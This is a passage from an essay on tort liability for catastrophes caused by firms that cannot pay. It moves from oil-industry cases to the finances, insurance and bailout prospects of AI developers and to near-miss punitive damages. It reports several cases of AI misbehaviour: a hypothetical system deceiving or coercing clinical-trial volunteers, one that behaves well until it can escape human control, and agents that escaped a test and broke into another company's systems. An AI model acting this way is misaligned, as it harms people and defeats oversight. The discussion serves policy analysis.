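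Che and Spier also assume that lenders cannot see how careful the owner is. The legal scholars Bebchuk and Fried argued that lenders who ranked behind victims would watch their borrowers closely. Whether they are right matters a lot for the firm in the last section, which has $20 billion of assets and $8 billion of secured debt. If victims rank ahead of lenders, its shareholders still have $12 billion to lose, or slightly less after the firm pays more interest. The firm becomes more careful only if the lenders, who now have $8 billion at risk, insist on precautions or charge less to borrowers who take them.

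Boomhower notes that Texas already ranks its own claim for clean-up costs ahead of secured lenders' claims. This prevents oil producers from using secured debt to shield their assets from those costs, but it cannot help when a firm's assets are worth less than the cost of plugging its wells.

### The Lac-Mégantic rail disaster

Late on 5 July 2013 an engineer working alone parked a train carrying crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a small town in Quebec. He set seven hand brakes and left a locomotive running to power the air brakes. The locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people and destroying much of the centre.

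The Montreal, Maine and Atlantic railway had C$25 million of liability insurance. It expected the clean-up alone to cost more than C$200 million, and within five weeks it had filed for bankruptcy in Canada and the United States. A buyer later paid about US$16 million for the business, less than the railway owed to a secured lender, the US Federal Railroad Administration. The insurance was therefore most of what the railway itself could pay its victims.

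About two dozen other companies, including oil suppliers, a refiner and firms that owned or leased out the tank cars, supplied most of a settlement of about C$450 million. In return, the victims gave up the right to sue them. The railway's insurance came to less than 6 per cent of that sum. Taxpayers paid much of the remaining cost. Quebec alone claimed more than C$400 million for its spending on the disaster and recovered only part of it. Canadian Pacific, which had hauled the oil for an earlier part of its journey, refused to contribute, and in 2022 a Quebec judge found it not liable.

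The victims recovered as much as they did because shipping crude oil by train involves many solvent businesses that victims can sue. If the railway had owned the cars and the oil, the fund might have been little larger than the insurance.

It is harder to say whether having so little to lose made the railway careless. Canada's Transportation Safety Board found that the railway had earlier repaired the locomotive's engine with an epoxy-like material that was not strong enough, partly because a standard repair would have taken time and money. A firm with few assets would be tempted to save money this way. But the board also calculated that the train needed at least 17 hand brakes, and setting ten more would have taken one man a few minutes. Even a nearly insolvent railway has enough reason to do that. Poor training and weak government inspection, which the board criticised, explain the failure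 to set enough brakes better than the railway's finances do.

### What changed when BP could pay

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. Oil escaped for 87 days. BP eventually put its total cost at about $65 billion, including clean-up, compensation and penalties.

Federal law would normally have capped BP's liability for economic losses and damage to nature at $75 million, on top of clean-up costs. BP waived the cap within weeks and promised $20 billion for a compensation fund. It suspended its dividend and sold tens of billions of dollars of assets. In 2015 it agreed to pay the federal government and five states a further $20.8 billion, much of it in instalments over more than a decade. BP could pay this much because it stayed in business. It had earned about $17 billion the year before the spill, and the people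 it harmed could draw on its future profits as well as on what it owned in 2010. The victims at Lac-Mégantic had no future profits to draw on, because the railway was up for sale within months.

BP was able to pay, which gave it a reason to be careful, but in 2014 a federal judge found that it had been grossly negligent. Shavell's model treats a company as one person who weighs the cost of care against the company's expected loss. But the people who made decisions about BP's well personally paid almost none of the $65 billion, and they may also have greatly underestimated the risk of a blowout.

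### From oil wells to catastrophes

The Texas results are the strongest evidence that firms take more care when they cannot avoid paying for the harm they cause, but we can infer little from the size of the effect about a company with billions of dollars. A producer with revenue of $250,000 a year may have almost nothing to lose from an accident. A company with $20 billion could pay only 2% of a possible $1 trillion loss, which makes it more judgment-proof, in proportion, than many of those producers were. But it would still lose $20 billion, so the theory predicts that it will buy cheap precautions against the disaster and neglect expensive ones and any that only limit the damage. Nobody has tested that prediction on firms of this size.

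Texas insurers could also tell careless producers from careful ones and charge accordingly, because state records listed 533 blowouts between 1990 and early 2014 and more than 11,000 rule violations. Researchers could use the same records to see whether the bond worked. But if a firm neglects a precaution against a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening, there will usually be no accident to reveal the neglect, so a good safety record is weak evidence that the firm has been careful.

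For the largest harms, there is also no comparison group. Boomhower could compare small producers with large ones that were able to pay for their accidents. If a disaster would cost more than any company owns, every firm that might cause it is judgment-proof, so there is no solvent firm to show how much more care a firm would take if it could pay.

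## Could today's AI developers pay for a catastrophe?

The richest AI developers could now pay for a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, but none could pay for one as costly as Covid-19. A year ago they could have paid for much less. In October 2025, Semafor reported that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had raised $32 billion in total. By June 2026 it had raised $141 billion, and in November its initial public offering raised about $80 billion more. How much of this would reach victims depends on what a court could seize, who else had a claim to it, and what the company was worth after the disaster.

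### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic had $131 billion in cash on hand at the end of June (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Among companies that are not banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more (Williams 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). In the November sale, Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares at $83 each (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*), which raised $79 billion before fees. The two sums total $210 billion, less whatever the company has spent since June, so $200 billion is a reasonable round figure for its cash.

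Anthropic's reported losses make it look much poorer than it is. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. But $94 billion of that loss was an accounting adjustment that used no cash. Investors had lent Anthropic money in return for notes that convert into shares, and as the company's value rose, accounting rules required it to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss.

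The operating result is a better guide to what a developer could pay. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The company attributed the loss to renting $5 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs more, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The business roughly breaks even, so for now it lacks the large profits that BP used to pay damages year after year.

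It has also promised to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), about $70 billion falls due within a year and about half of the total by 2030. About $214 billion is for deals that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Other contracts require it to pay even for computers it does not use. The $200 billion therefore shows only what Anthropic had at one moment, and a court cannot seize any of that money once Anthropic has spent it on computing time.

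These contracts would also leave less for victims in a bankruptcy. A bankrupt company can abandon a contract, but the supplier may then claim its losses as an unsecured creditor, with the same priority as accident victims. Suppose Anthropic had $200 billion left and owed its victims $1 trillion. The victims would receive 20 cents on the dollar, or about 15 cents if suppliers had valid claims for another $300 billion. The $300 billion is illustrative, and the actual claims could be smaller because suppliers could rent the computers to somebody else, unless the disaster had also destroyed the demand for AI.

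A court could also sell Anthropic's models, but a model that had just helped cause a catastrophe might be worth very little, and a government might forbid anyone to run it.

### What the shares are worth, before and after

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion. The company can't spend that sum, which is the value of its shareholders' stakes. It can raise cash by selling new shares, but only at the price investors will pay after a catastrophe. BP's shares lost about half their value within two months of the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout, even though nearly all its other wells were still producing. Anthropic's share price depends mostly on profits it has yet to earn. Investors would refuse to buy new shares if the victims' claims exceeded the value of the business, because their money would go to the victims.

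The company's value before the disaster still matters for deterrence. If a catastrophe destroyed the company, its shareholders would lose $1.5 trillion, whether or not any of it reached the victims. The prospect of that loss, which is more than seven times the company's cash, gives them a strong reason to want precautions.

Liability supplies only part of that reason. If customers would leave and regulators would shut the models down anyway, costing shareholders $1.3 trillion, lawsuits could take only the remaining $200 billion. That loss of share value, like a lawsuit, also depends on people knowing who was responsible. Ortutay reports worries about an AI bubble. If one burst, share prices would fall, and developers would have less to lose from an accident just when they were most tempted to save money on safety.

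All of this assumes, as Shavell's model does, that a company cares only about money. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, that it must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. So it might take precautions that Shavell's model predicts it would skip. But it also warns that holding back an AI model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

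### OpenAI and the technology giants

OpenAI does not plan to sell shares to the public until 2027, so less is known about its finances. It had total assets of just over $50 billion at the end of 2025, nearly half of it cash, and raised $122 billion in early 2026. These figures come from 赵 (2026), *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report on the audited accounts. OpenAI also spends quickly. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reports a $21 billion loss for 2025. If all the new money has arrived and losses have not grown too much, OpenAI could probably pay something over $100 billion.

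OpenAI owns few physical assets because it rents most of its computers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reports that the company spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment in a quarter and had no debt. A court would find little to seize apart from cash, shares in other companies and the models. But with no secured lenders to be paid first, victims would have a better claim to those assets.

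Google, Microsoft and Meta are in a much stronger position to pay, because most of their income comes from advertising, office software and cloud computing. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned $132 billion in 2025 and ended the year with about $415 billion more in assets than debts. Microsoft earned $102 billion in the year to June 2025 and ended it with about $344 billion more in assets than debts. Meta earned $60 billion in 2025 and ended the year with about $217 billion more in assets than debts.

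Alphabet's future profits matter more than its cash. If its other businesses survived the disaster, ten years of profits at the 2025 rate would come to $1.3 trillion. Victims could collect from those profits only if the court held the parent company liable, rather than a subsidiary with few assets, and the parent could not use bankruptcy to escape the unpaid balance.

### What insurers will cover

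Anthropic warns in its prospectus's risk factors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that a catastrophic incident could do more harm than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", has the capacity to cover (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also doubts whether insurers have the expertise.

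Lawyers tend to list everything that might go wrong in a company's risk factors, partly to protect it from its own shareholders, but in this case the insurance industry agrees. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, told the Financial Times in 2025 that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that build AI models. In the same report, *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, two people familiar with OpenAI's policy said it covered up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while another said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million was less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's assets at the time.

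Insurance has already fallen short for a loss much smaller than a catastrophe. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had copied. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not cover the full amount. According to EconoFact, some developers have considered "self-insuring" by setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. This keeps the money from being spent on something else but does not increase the company's total assets.

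Insurers are also withdrawing AI cover from the businesses that use these models. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI, to be added to several kinds of professional and directors' liability policy. AIG and Great American asked state regulators for permission to offer similar exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies pay when a business injures a stranger or damages property, but the broadest exclusion removes cover for injury or damage arising from generative AI.

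Some insurance for AI is still available. Munich Re has insured companies against the failure of their AI systems since 2018, and several start-ups now specialise in AI insurance. Trout names Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and his own employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These firms mostly serve businesses worried about a chatbot that gives bad advice or an agent that deletes a database. Such policies are useful, but their limits are typically in the millions of dollars.

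Insurers hold back partly because they lack reliable records of past AI losses to estimate future ones. For catastrophes, the bigger problem is that many losses would occur at once. An insurer can cover a million houses against fire because few of them burn at the same time. If thousands of companies use one model and it develops the same dangerous fault everywhere, they would all claim together. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide at the end of 2024, and they also need it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

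More data may reduce the first problem. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes a federal database of AI incidents and notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. A database of small incidents would be less informative about a catastrophe that has never happened.

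### Trout's $20 billion test

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout asks whether leading developers would be insolvent if they owed about $20 billion, the amount he thinks insurers could feasibly cover. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would probably gain from the compulsory insurance he recommends. He discloses this and says that he did the research before he joined and that the company did not pay for it.

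The answer has changed since he wrote. At the end of 2025, a $20 billion judgment would have taken most of OpenAI's cash. Its assets would still have exceeded its debts on paper, but it was losing money so fast that it would soon have needed new investors, who might have refused. In late 2026, the same judgment would take about a tenth of Anthropic's cash, perhaps a sixth of OpenAI's, or less than two months of Alphabet's profit.

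If insurers could cover at most $20 billion, the largest developers can already pay as much as insurers could, and they are judgment-proof only for harm far above that limit. This weakens one argument for making them buy insurance, but Trout thinks insurers could also correct for overconfident founders and for a race between companies that leaves safety research underfunded. A smaller developer with $2 billion would easily fail his test.

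### How large could the bill be?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost, so other disasters have to serve as a guide. A blackout in August 2003 left 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, most of them for a day or two, and cost $4 billion to $10 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost about $200 billion in 2024 dollars.

A deliberate attack on the power grid could cost more. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and researchers at Cambridge imagined hackers damaging generators in the north-eastern United States and leaving 93 million people without power. They put the loss at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States alone $16 trillion. About half was lost output, and the rest was the value they placed on deaths and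 damaged health.

| Disaster | Estimated cost | Share payable with $20 billion | Share payable with $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout of 2003 | $4–10 billion | All | All |
| Hurricane Katrina | $200 billion | 10% | All |
| Attack on the grid, milder version | $243 billion | 8% | 82% |
| Attack on the grid, worst version | $1 trillion | 2% | 20% |
| Covid-19 in the United States | $16 trillion | 0.1% | 1% |

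The extra wealth can give a developer a reason to pay for safety. A strictly liable firm with $20 billion would gain nothing from the earlier $10 million measure, which would limit a $1 trillion accident to $100 billion. With $200 billion, the firm would keep half its assets if the measure worked, so it would buy the measure. But if the measure limited a $16 trillion pandemic to $1 trillion, the richer firm would be ruined either way and would gain nothing by paying for it.

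A developer may not be legally liable for all of these costs. In most American states, people who lose money but suffer no injury or property damage usually can't recover the loss from a stranger. A restaurant that closes because a hacker has shut down the grid may have no claim for its lost income. A developer might therefore be able to pay every judgment against it and still bear only a small part of the harm it had caused, in which case its solvency would make liability look more effective than it was.

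Better estimates are possible. Under the federal terrorism insurance programme, the US government describes imaginary attacks to insurers, such as a radioactive bomb in Atlanta, and asks what they would cost. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes doing the same for AI. The results would be uncertain, but they would at least give courts, insurers and legislators common figures. No sum could cover some harms, such as the end of organised society.

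### Small companies and open models

Most businesses that use AI are far poorer than the companies that build the leading models. Suppose a start-up with $2 million lets an AI agent control equipment at chemical plants, with a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $500 million of harm. Spending $100,000 on testing would halve that chance and reduce expected harm by $2.5 million. But the start-up would save only $10,000 under strict liability and at most $20,000 under negligence, so it skips the testing. A company with $200 billion would pay for the testing if a court could hold it liable for the same accident.

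Contracts can move some of this liability to a richer company. Sellers reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. If such a promise covered injuries to people outside the contract, it would help a small customer compensate them. It would also add to the claims on Anthropic's assets if a disaster involved many customers at once.

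Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may leave victims with even less. Meta, which has released many such models, is rich, but other developers are university groups, volunteers or small companies that earn nothing when a stranger uses their work. A small developer may have closed by the time anyone sues. A rich foreign developer may keep its money where an American judgment is hard to enforce. Once copies have spread, the developer can't withdraw them or monitor their use, so it must take most of its precautions before release.

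A user may also remove a model's safeguards and cause the harm deliberately. The user is then the obvious person to sue, but few such users could pay for the damage from an epidemic. The developer might also be liable, but if it has no assets, liability would make little difference to its incentives.

### The expectation of a rescue

Even a company that could pay for the harm may take too little care if it expects the government to pay instead. Economists call this "charity hazard". Trout defines it as the way an expected bailout or subsidy limits what a company could lose. The government might lend the company money, cap its liability, or compensate victims in exchange for their right to sue.

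In the first example from Shavell's model, a $300 million precaution cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A firm with $200 billion can pay for the whole accident, so the precaution saves it $1 billion on average, and the firm takes it. If the firm is certain that the government will cover everything above $20 billion, the average saving falls to $200 million, and the firm skips the precaution. A firm that is unsure will skip it only if it puts the chance of such a rescue above 87.5 per cent. When a precaution is more expensive, a smaller chance of rescue is enough to deter the firm. If this one cost $900 million, the firm would skip it if it put the chance above 12.5 per cent.

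Congress has rescued an industry after a disaster before. Eleven days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush signed a law that limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover. It also gave the industry $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Victims could claim from a public fund if they gave up most of their rights to sue. The law kept the airlines flying and compensated thousands of families quickly. It also gave other industries reason to think that Congress might change the rules on who pays after a large enough disaster.

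An AI developer might also hope for a government bailout. Governments and businesses increasingly depend on its models, and a sudden failure would hurt the companies to which it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars. American officials would also worry about losing ground to China. In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that there would be no federal bailout for the industry, because other developers could take the place of one that failed. That is a good reason to let a badly run company go bankrupt, but it is less convincing after a catastrophe that frightened customers away from every developer. A government facing millions of unpaid victims also might not feel bound by an adviser's earlier statement.

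Anthropic has less reason than most developers to count on government help. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology in February 2026, and Nolan describes its continuing court battle with the Pentagon, which has labelled the company a national security risk. Political favour can change, however, and a developer may have to decide on precautions years before it knows who will be in office when something goes wrong.

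The terms of a rescue matter as much as its likelihood. When the US government saved the insurer AIG in 2008, it took nearly 80 per cent of the company, and existing shareholders lost most of their stake. If AI investors expected the same treatment, the prospect of a rescue would do little to make them careless. But lenders and suppliers would still have less reason to ask how safely the developer was run if they expected the government to pay them in full.

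## What deterrence is left if the harm would end the courts?

If an AI disaster destroyed the courts, neither a developer with $200 billion nor a start-up with $2 million would pay damages, so the threat of being sued over it gives neither a reason to prevent it. Any deterrence would have to come from other sources, such as the leaders' own wish to survive or lawsuits over smaller accidents with the same cause.

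### Three kinds of uncollectable harm

In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil describes three kinds of harm for which victims could not collect their damages. Human extinction would leave nobody to bring a lawsuit. A lesser disaster might disrupt society so badly that the legal system stopped working. A loss such as a million deaths might leave the courts working but cost more than any firm or insurer could pay.

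This last limit can move, because what firms and insurers can pay depends on how much money they have. Weil understood in 2024 that insurance policies tended to stop at about $10 billion, although his *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would start from a low figure and let a developer raise it by showing it could buy more cover. Extra capital also improves a firm's incentives here.

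Extra capital does not deter a firm from causing harm that would end the courts, because no court would be left to make it pay. An insolvent firm loses everything it has if the courts survive, so a precaution that keeps a disaster from ending them could increase what the firm has to pay. Suppose an emergency shutdown system would reduce such a disaster to one that costs $1 trillion. For a firm with $200 billion, installing the system would raise its payment to victims from nothing to the full $200 billion. The shareholders would probably be ruined in both cases, since few companies would keep their value in a ruined society, so they would gain nothing by paying for the system.

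Fines and prison sentences have the same weakness, because they need prosecutors and judges.

Extinction would leave victims no chance of payment, but a breakdown of the courts might be local or temporary. A foreign court could still seize any assets the company kept abroad, and the courts at home might reopen after some years. In either case, victims would have some chance of payment, though they might have lost the evidence they needed and the company might no longer exist.

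Some proposals rely on liability that begins only after a catastrophe. In a 2024 letter to California legislators about a bill to regulate frontier AI, Anthropic favoured "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Weil objected that this could not address the risk of extinction, which Anthropic's own chief executive had publicly called a global priority. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, has the same limit. It argues for strict liability for developers of the most powerful models if they cause catastrophic harm. Strict liability could matter a great deal after a $200 billion power failure, but it would add nothing to the deterrent against extinction.

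Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) treats harms for which the law gives no claim as a separate problem. Its example is a company that publishes an open model and so helps foreign competitors catch up. A rival then rushes out a dangerous system to stay ahead. The victims could sue the rival but not the company that published the model, even if that company were rich and the courts were working normally.

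### An expected loss of $80 trillion

Suppose that releasing an AI system carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, says American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $80 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year. The developer would expect to pay nothing for that risk, because no court would be left to award damages.

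If a court survived to take $200 billion from the developer, the expected payment would be $200 million. This is a 400,000th of the expected loss, but it would still give the developer a financial reason to take some cheap precautions. If no court survived, liability would give it no such reason. A $1 billion precaution that halved the risk would be worth $40 trillion to society but would save the developer nothing in damages.

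The $10 million figure comes from what people will give up to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 workers would accept $100 less in pay to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would give up $10 million to prevent one expected death. This method is hard to extend to extinction. People in poor countries would give up less because they have less, and many philosophers deny that this makes their lives less valuable. The total of $80 quadrillion also far exceeds all the wealth in the world, so nobody could pay it. It leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and philosophers disagree about how much those people matter.

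Courts would use a lower figure because, as Weil points out, American tort awards for a death generally leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim.

The $1 billion precaution prevents 4 million deaths on average, so it is worth buying if a life is worth more than $250. But buying it saves the developer nothing in damages, however highly a life is valued.

The probability is disputed too. Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at no more than 10 per cent. When an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a 10 per cent chance, he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'* (2026). Hubinger's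 figure covers all of AI, and the risk from any one system may be far smaller. But even a one-in-a-million chance would mean an expected loss of $80 billion, for which the developer would still expect to pay nothing.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused AI companies of warning about extinction while asking for a "liability shield", and said the government would not give them one. The refusal may matter for smaller disasters, but it can't deter companies from risking extinction, because nobody would be left to sue them with or without a shield.

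### Would the leaders' fear of death be enough?

An executive at an AI company can keep her house and find another job if the company goes bankrupt, but she would die in an extinction along with everyone else. The risk to her own life may seem to be enough of a deterrent, even if the law cannot provide one.

Some leaders do seem to be afraid. In September 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to make AI more capable at a slower pace, because AI was increasingly able to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company during a test (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whether or not rivals did the same. Altman called the risk of extinction "unacceptable", and says in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*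 (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Statements like these are easy to make, but letting outsiders inspect a company's work is a real concession, and no damages award forced Anthropic to make it. A leader who believes there is a 10 per cent chance that her next system will kill her and her family has a stronger reason to be careful than any court could give her.

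At lower risks, an executive's private gain can easily outweigh her fear of dying in the catastrophe. Weil imagines a company with a 50 per cent chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million a life, the world's expected loss of $80 billion exceeds the company's expected gain of $50 billion. If the chief executive owns 2 per cent of the company, her share of that gain is $1 billion. Even if she values her own life at $10 billion, her expected loss from a one-in-a-million chance of dying is only $10,000.

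At a 1-in-1,000 risk, the cost to her rises to $10 million, still far below $1 billion, and the two are equal only when the risk reaches 10 per cent. Few people think about their own deaths in this way, and many would refuse the gamble at a much lower risk. But if the industry released 100 systems, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction, the combined risk would be almost 10 per cent, even though each release seemed worthwhile to the person who approved it.

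The gain could also be medical. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Someone who hopes for such cures might accept a risk on behalf of everyone, herself included, for unselfish reasons.

A leader may also think that a rival will run the dangerous system if she does not. Suppose she puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and is 90 per cent sure that a rival would go ahead with an equally dangerous system. Holding back would cut her risk of death only from 10 to 9 per cent. By the same reckoning, that reduction is worth $100 million to her, but holding back would cost her the $1 billion. If she thinks the rival is more careless than she is, she may even believe that going first is safer.

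Amodei makes a version of this argument in his essay. He writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and most of the slowdown he proposes depends on coordination between companies and then between governments. Mowshowitz finds the same argument in Anthropic's prospectus. In his summary, the company will accept the outside evaluators but will not slow down alone, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve self-improving AI. Bessent replies that the companies "can slow down any time they want to". Each of them can, but one that slows down alone gives up its profits and may make itself only slightly safer.

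How much leaders fear extinction also depends on how likely they think it is, and some in the industry are optimists. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction, and ten developers could each build it. Each would release it if it estimated the risk at below 1 per cent, and each has a one-in-ten chance of estimating it that low. If their errors are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them releases the system. The others' caution does not prevent this, because the most optimistic developer moves first.

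Filan raised a similar worry with Weil, who called it fair and gave the example of Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not really believe in the danger. Weil proposed making developers buy insurance, so that a more cautious party would also have to approve the risk. But he accepted that a system everyone considered safe might still kill everyone, and he thought no policy short of an outright ban would prevent that.

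Fear of death is an even weaker deterrent when the likely result is a breakdown of society that some people would survive, because a rich executive might reasonably expect to be one of them.

### What lawsuits over smaller harms can still do

Liability can reduce the risk of extinction indirectly if the same carelessness also causes smaller harms. Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some become seriously ill. These people can sue because the courts are still working and the developer can pay. To avoid such suits, the developer might find a way to make its systems honest, which would also make them less dangerous if they had the chance to do something worse.

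The size of this benefit depends on the size of the smaller harm. Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs $500 million and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction, and one precaution would halve both risks. The precaution would save the developer $50 million in expected damages, so the developer would pay $30 million for it but not $80 million, even though $80 million would be only $20 for each death prevented on average. Damages for near misses would make the developer pay for what might have happened as well as for what did, giving it a reason to spend more on precautions.

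With or without such damages, liability for the smaller harm reduces the catastrophic risk only if the same precautions reduce both. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* measures this relationship as an elasticity, the percentage fall in the catastrophic risk divided by the percentage fall in the smaller harm. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the smaller harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent.

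The elasticity could be close to zero for the system in the clinical trial. The developer might stop the lawsuits by adding a filter that blocks deceptive messages to volunteers, but the system would be just as willing to deceive people when it could get away with it. Weil describes a more patient system that would serve its users faithfully until it had an opportunity to escape human control. Such a system would cause no small harms, so nobody would learn of the danger from a lawsuit. In the interview, he says he worries that companies might "iron out" the cases that lead to lawsuits without solving the larger problem.

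Other precautions reduce only the catastrophic risk, and ordinary lawsuits give a developer little reason to buy them:

| Precaution | Effect on ordinary lawsuits | Effect on catastrophic risk | Do ordinary lawsuits encourage it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that makes a system honest | Fewer | Lower | Yes |
| A filter on messages to trial volunteers | Fewer | Little change | Yes |
| Stronger protection against a foreign state stealing the model | Little change | Lower | Hardly |

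Weil wrote in 2024 that he saw no strong reason to expect the cheapest precautions against small harms to leave the catastrophic risk in place, but he accepted that they might. He still favours liability, and his *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for catastrophic risks.

The attack that alarmed Amodei shows how hard it is to tell whether the condition holds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could have done catastrophic damage. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet, possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

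If he is right, the small harm and the potential catastrophe have the same cause, but a remedy for the first may not prevent the second. A company could isolate its test computers more securely or change its training so that agents stop attacking targets nobody asked them to attack. Better isolation might prevent lawsuits over today's agents and still fail against more capable ones. Better training, if it worked, would reduce both dangers. A company that cares only about damages will choose whichever costs less, so its choice will reduce the catastrophic risk only if the cheapest way to avoid lawsuits also does so.

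## Can damages for near misses replace the suits that could never be brought?

A catastrophe could destroy the courts that would hear a suit over it, but courts can hear suits over near misses, which are incidents that did limited harm but could have led to harm for which no one could collect damages. Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, proposes making the developer in a near-miss case pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it did. In theory, such awards can make the damages a developer expects to pay equal to the full expected harm. They do so only if near misses are far more common than catastrophes and the developer can afford each award. The US Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages are another obstacle.

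### Paying for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil describes his proposal in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* as a way to "pull forward" liability. Because a developer couldn't pay after a catastrophe, it would pay beforehand, in lawsuits that courts can still hear. The extra damages would be punitive in form but would work more like a charge for risk than a punishment. A developer would owe them for ordinary negligence, or for no fault at all under strict liability, without proof of malice or recklessness. In October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Weil was still arguing that current law fell short.

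In Weil's example of a clinical trial, an AI system deceives 100 volunteers, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Suppose a jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would award each volunteer $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, raising the developer's total bill from $10 million to just over $2 billion.

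Deterrence depends on what the developer pays, so a volunteer awarded 200 times her loss need not keep the whole windfall. Oregon, for example, already takes 70 per cent of punitive awards for public funds.

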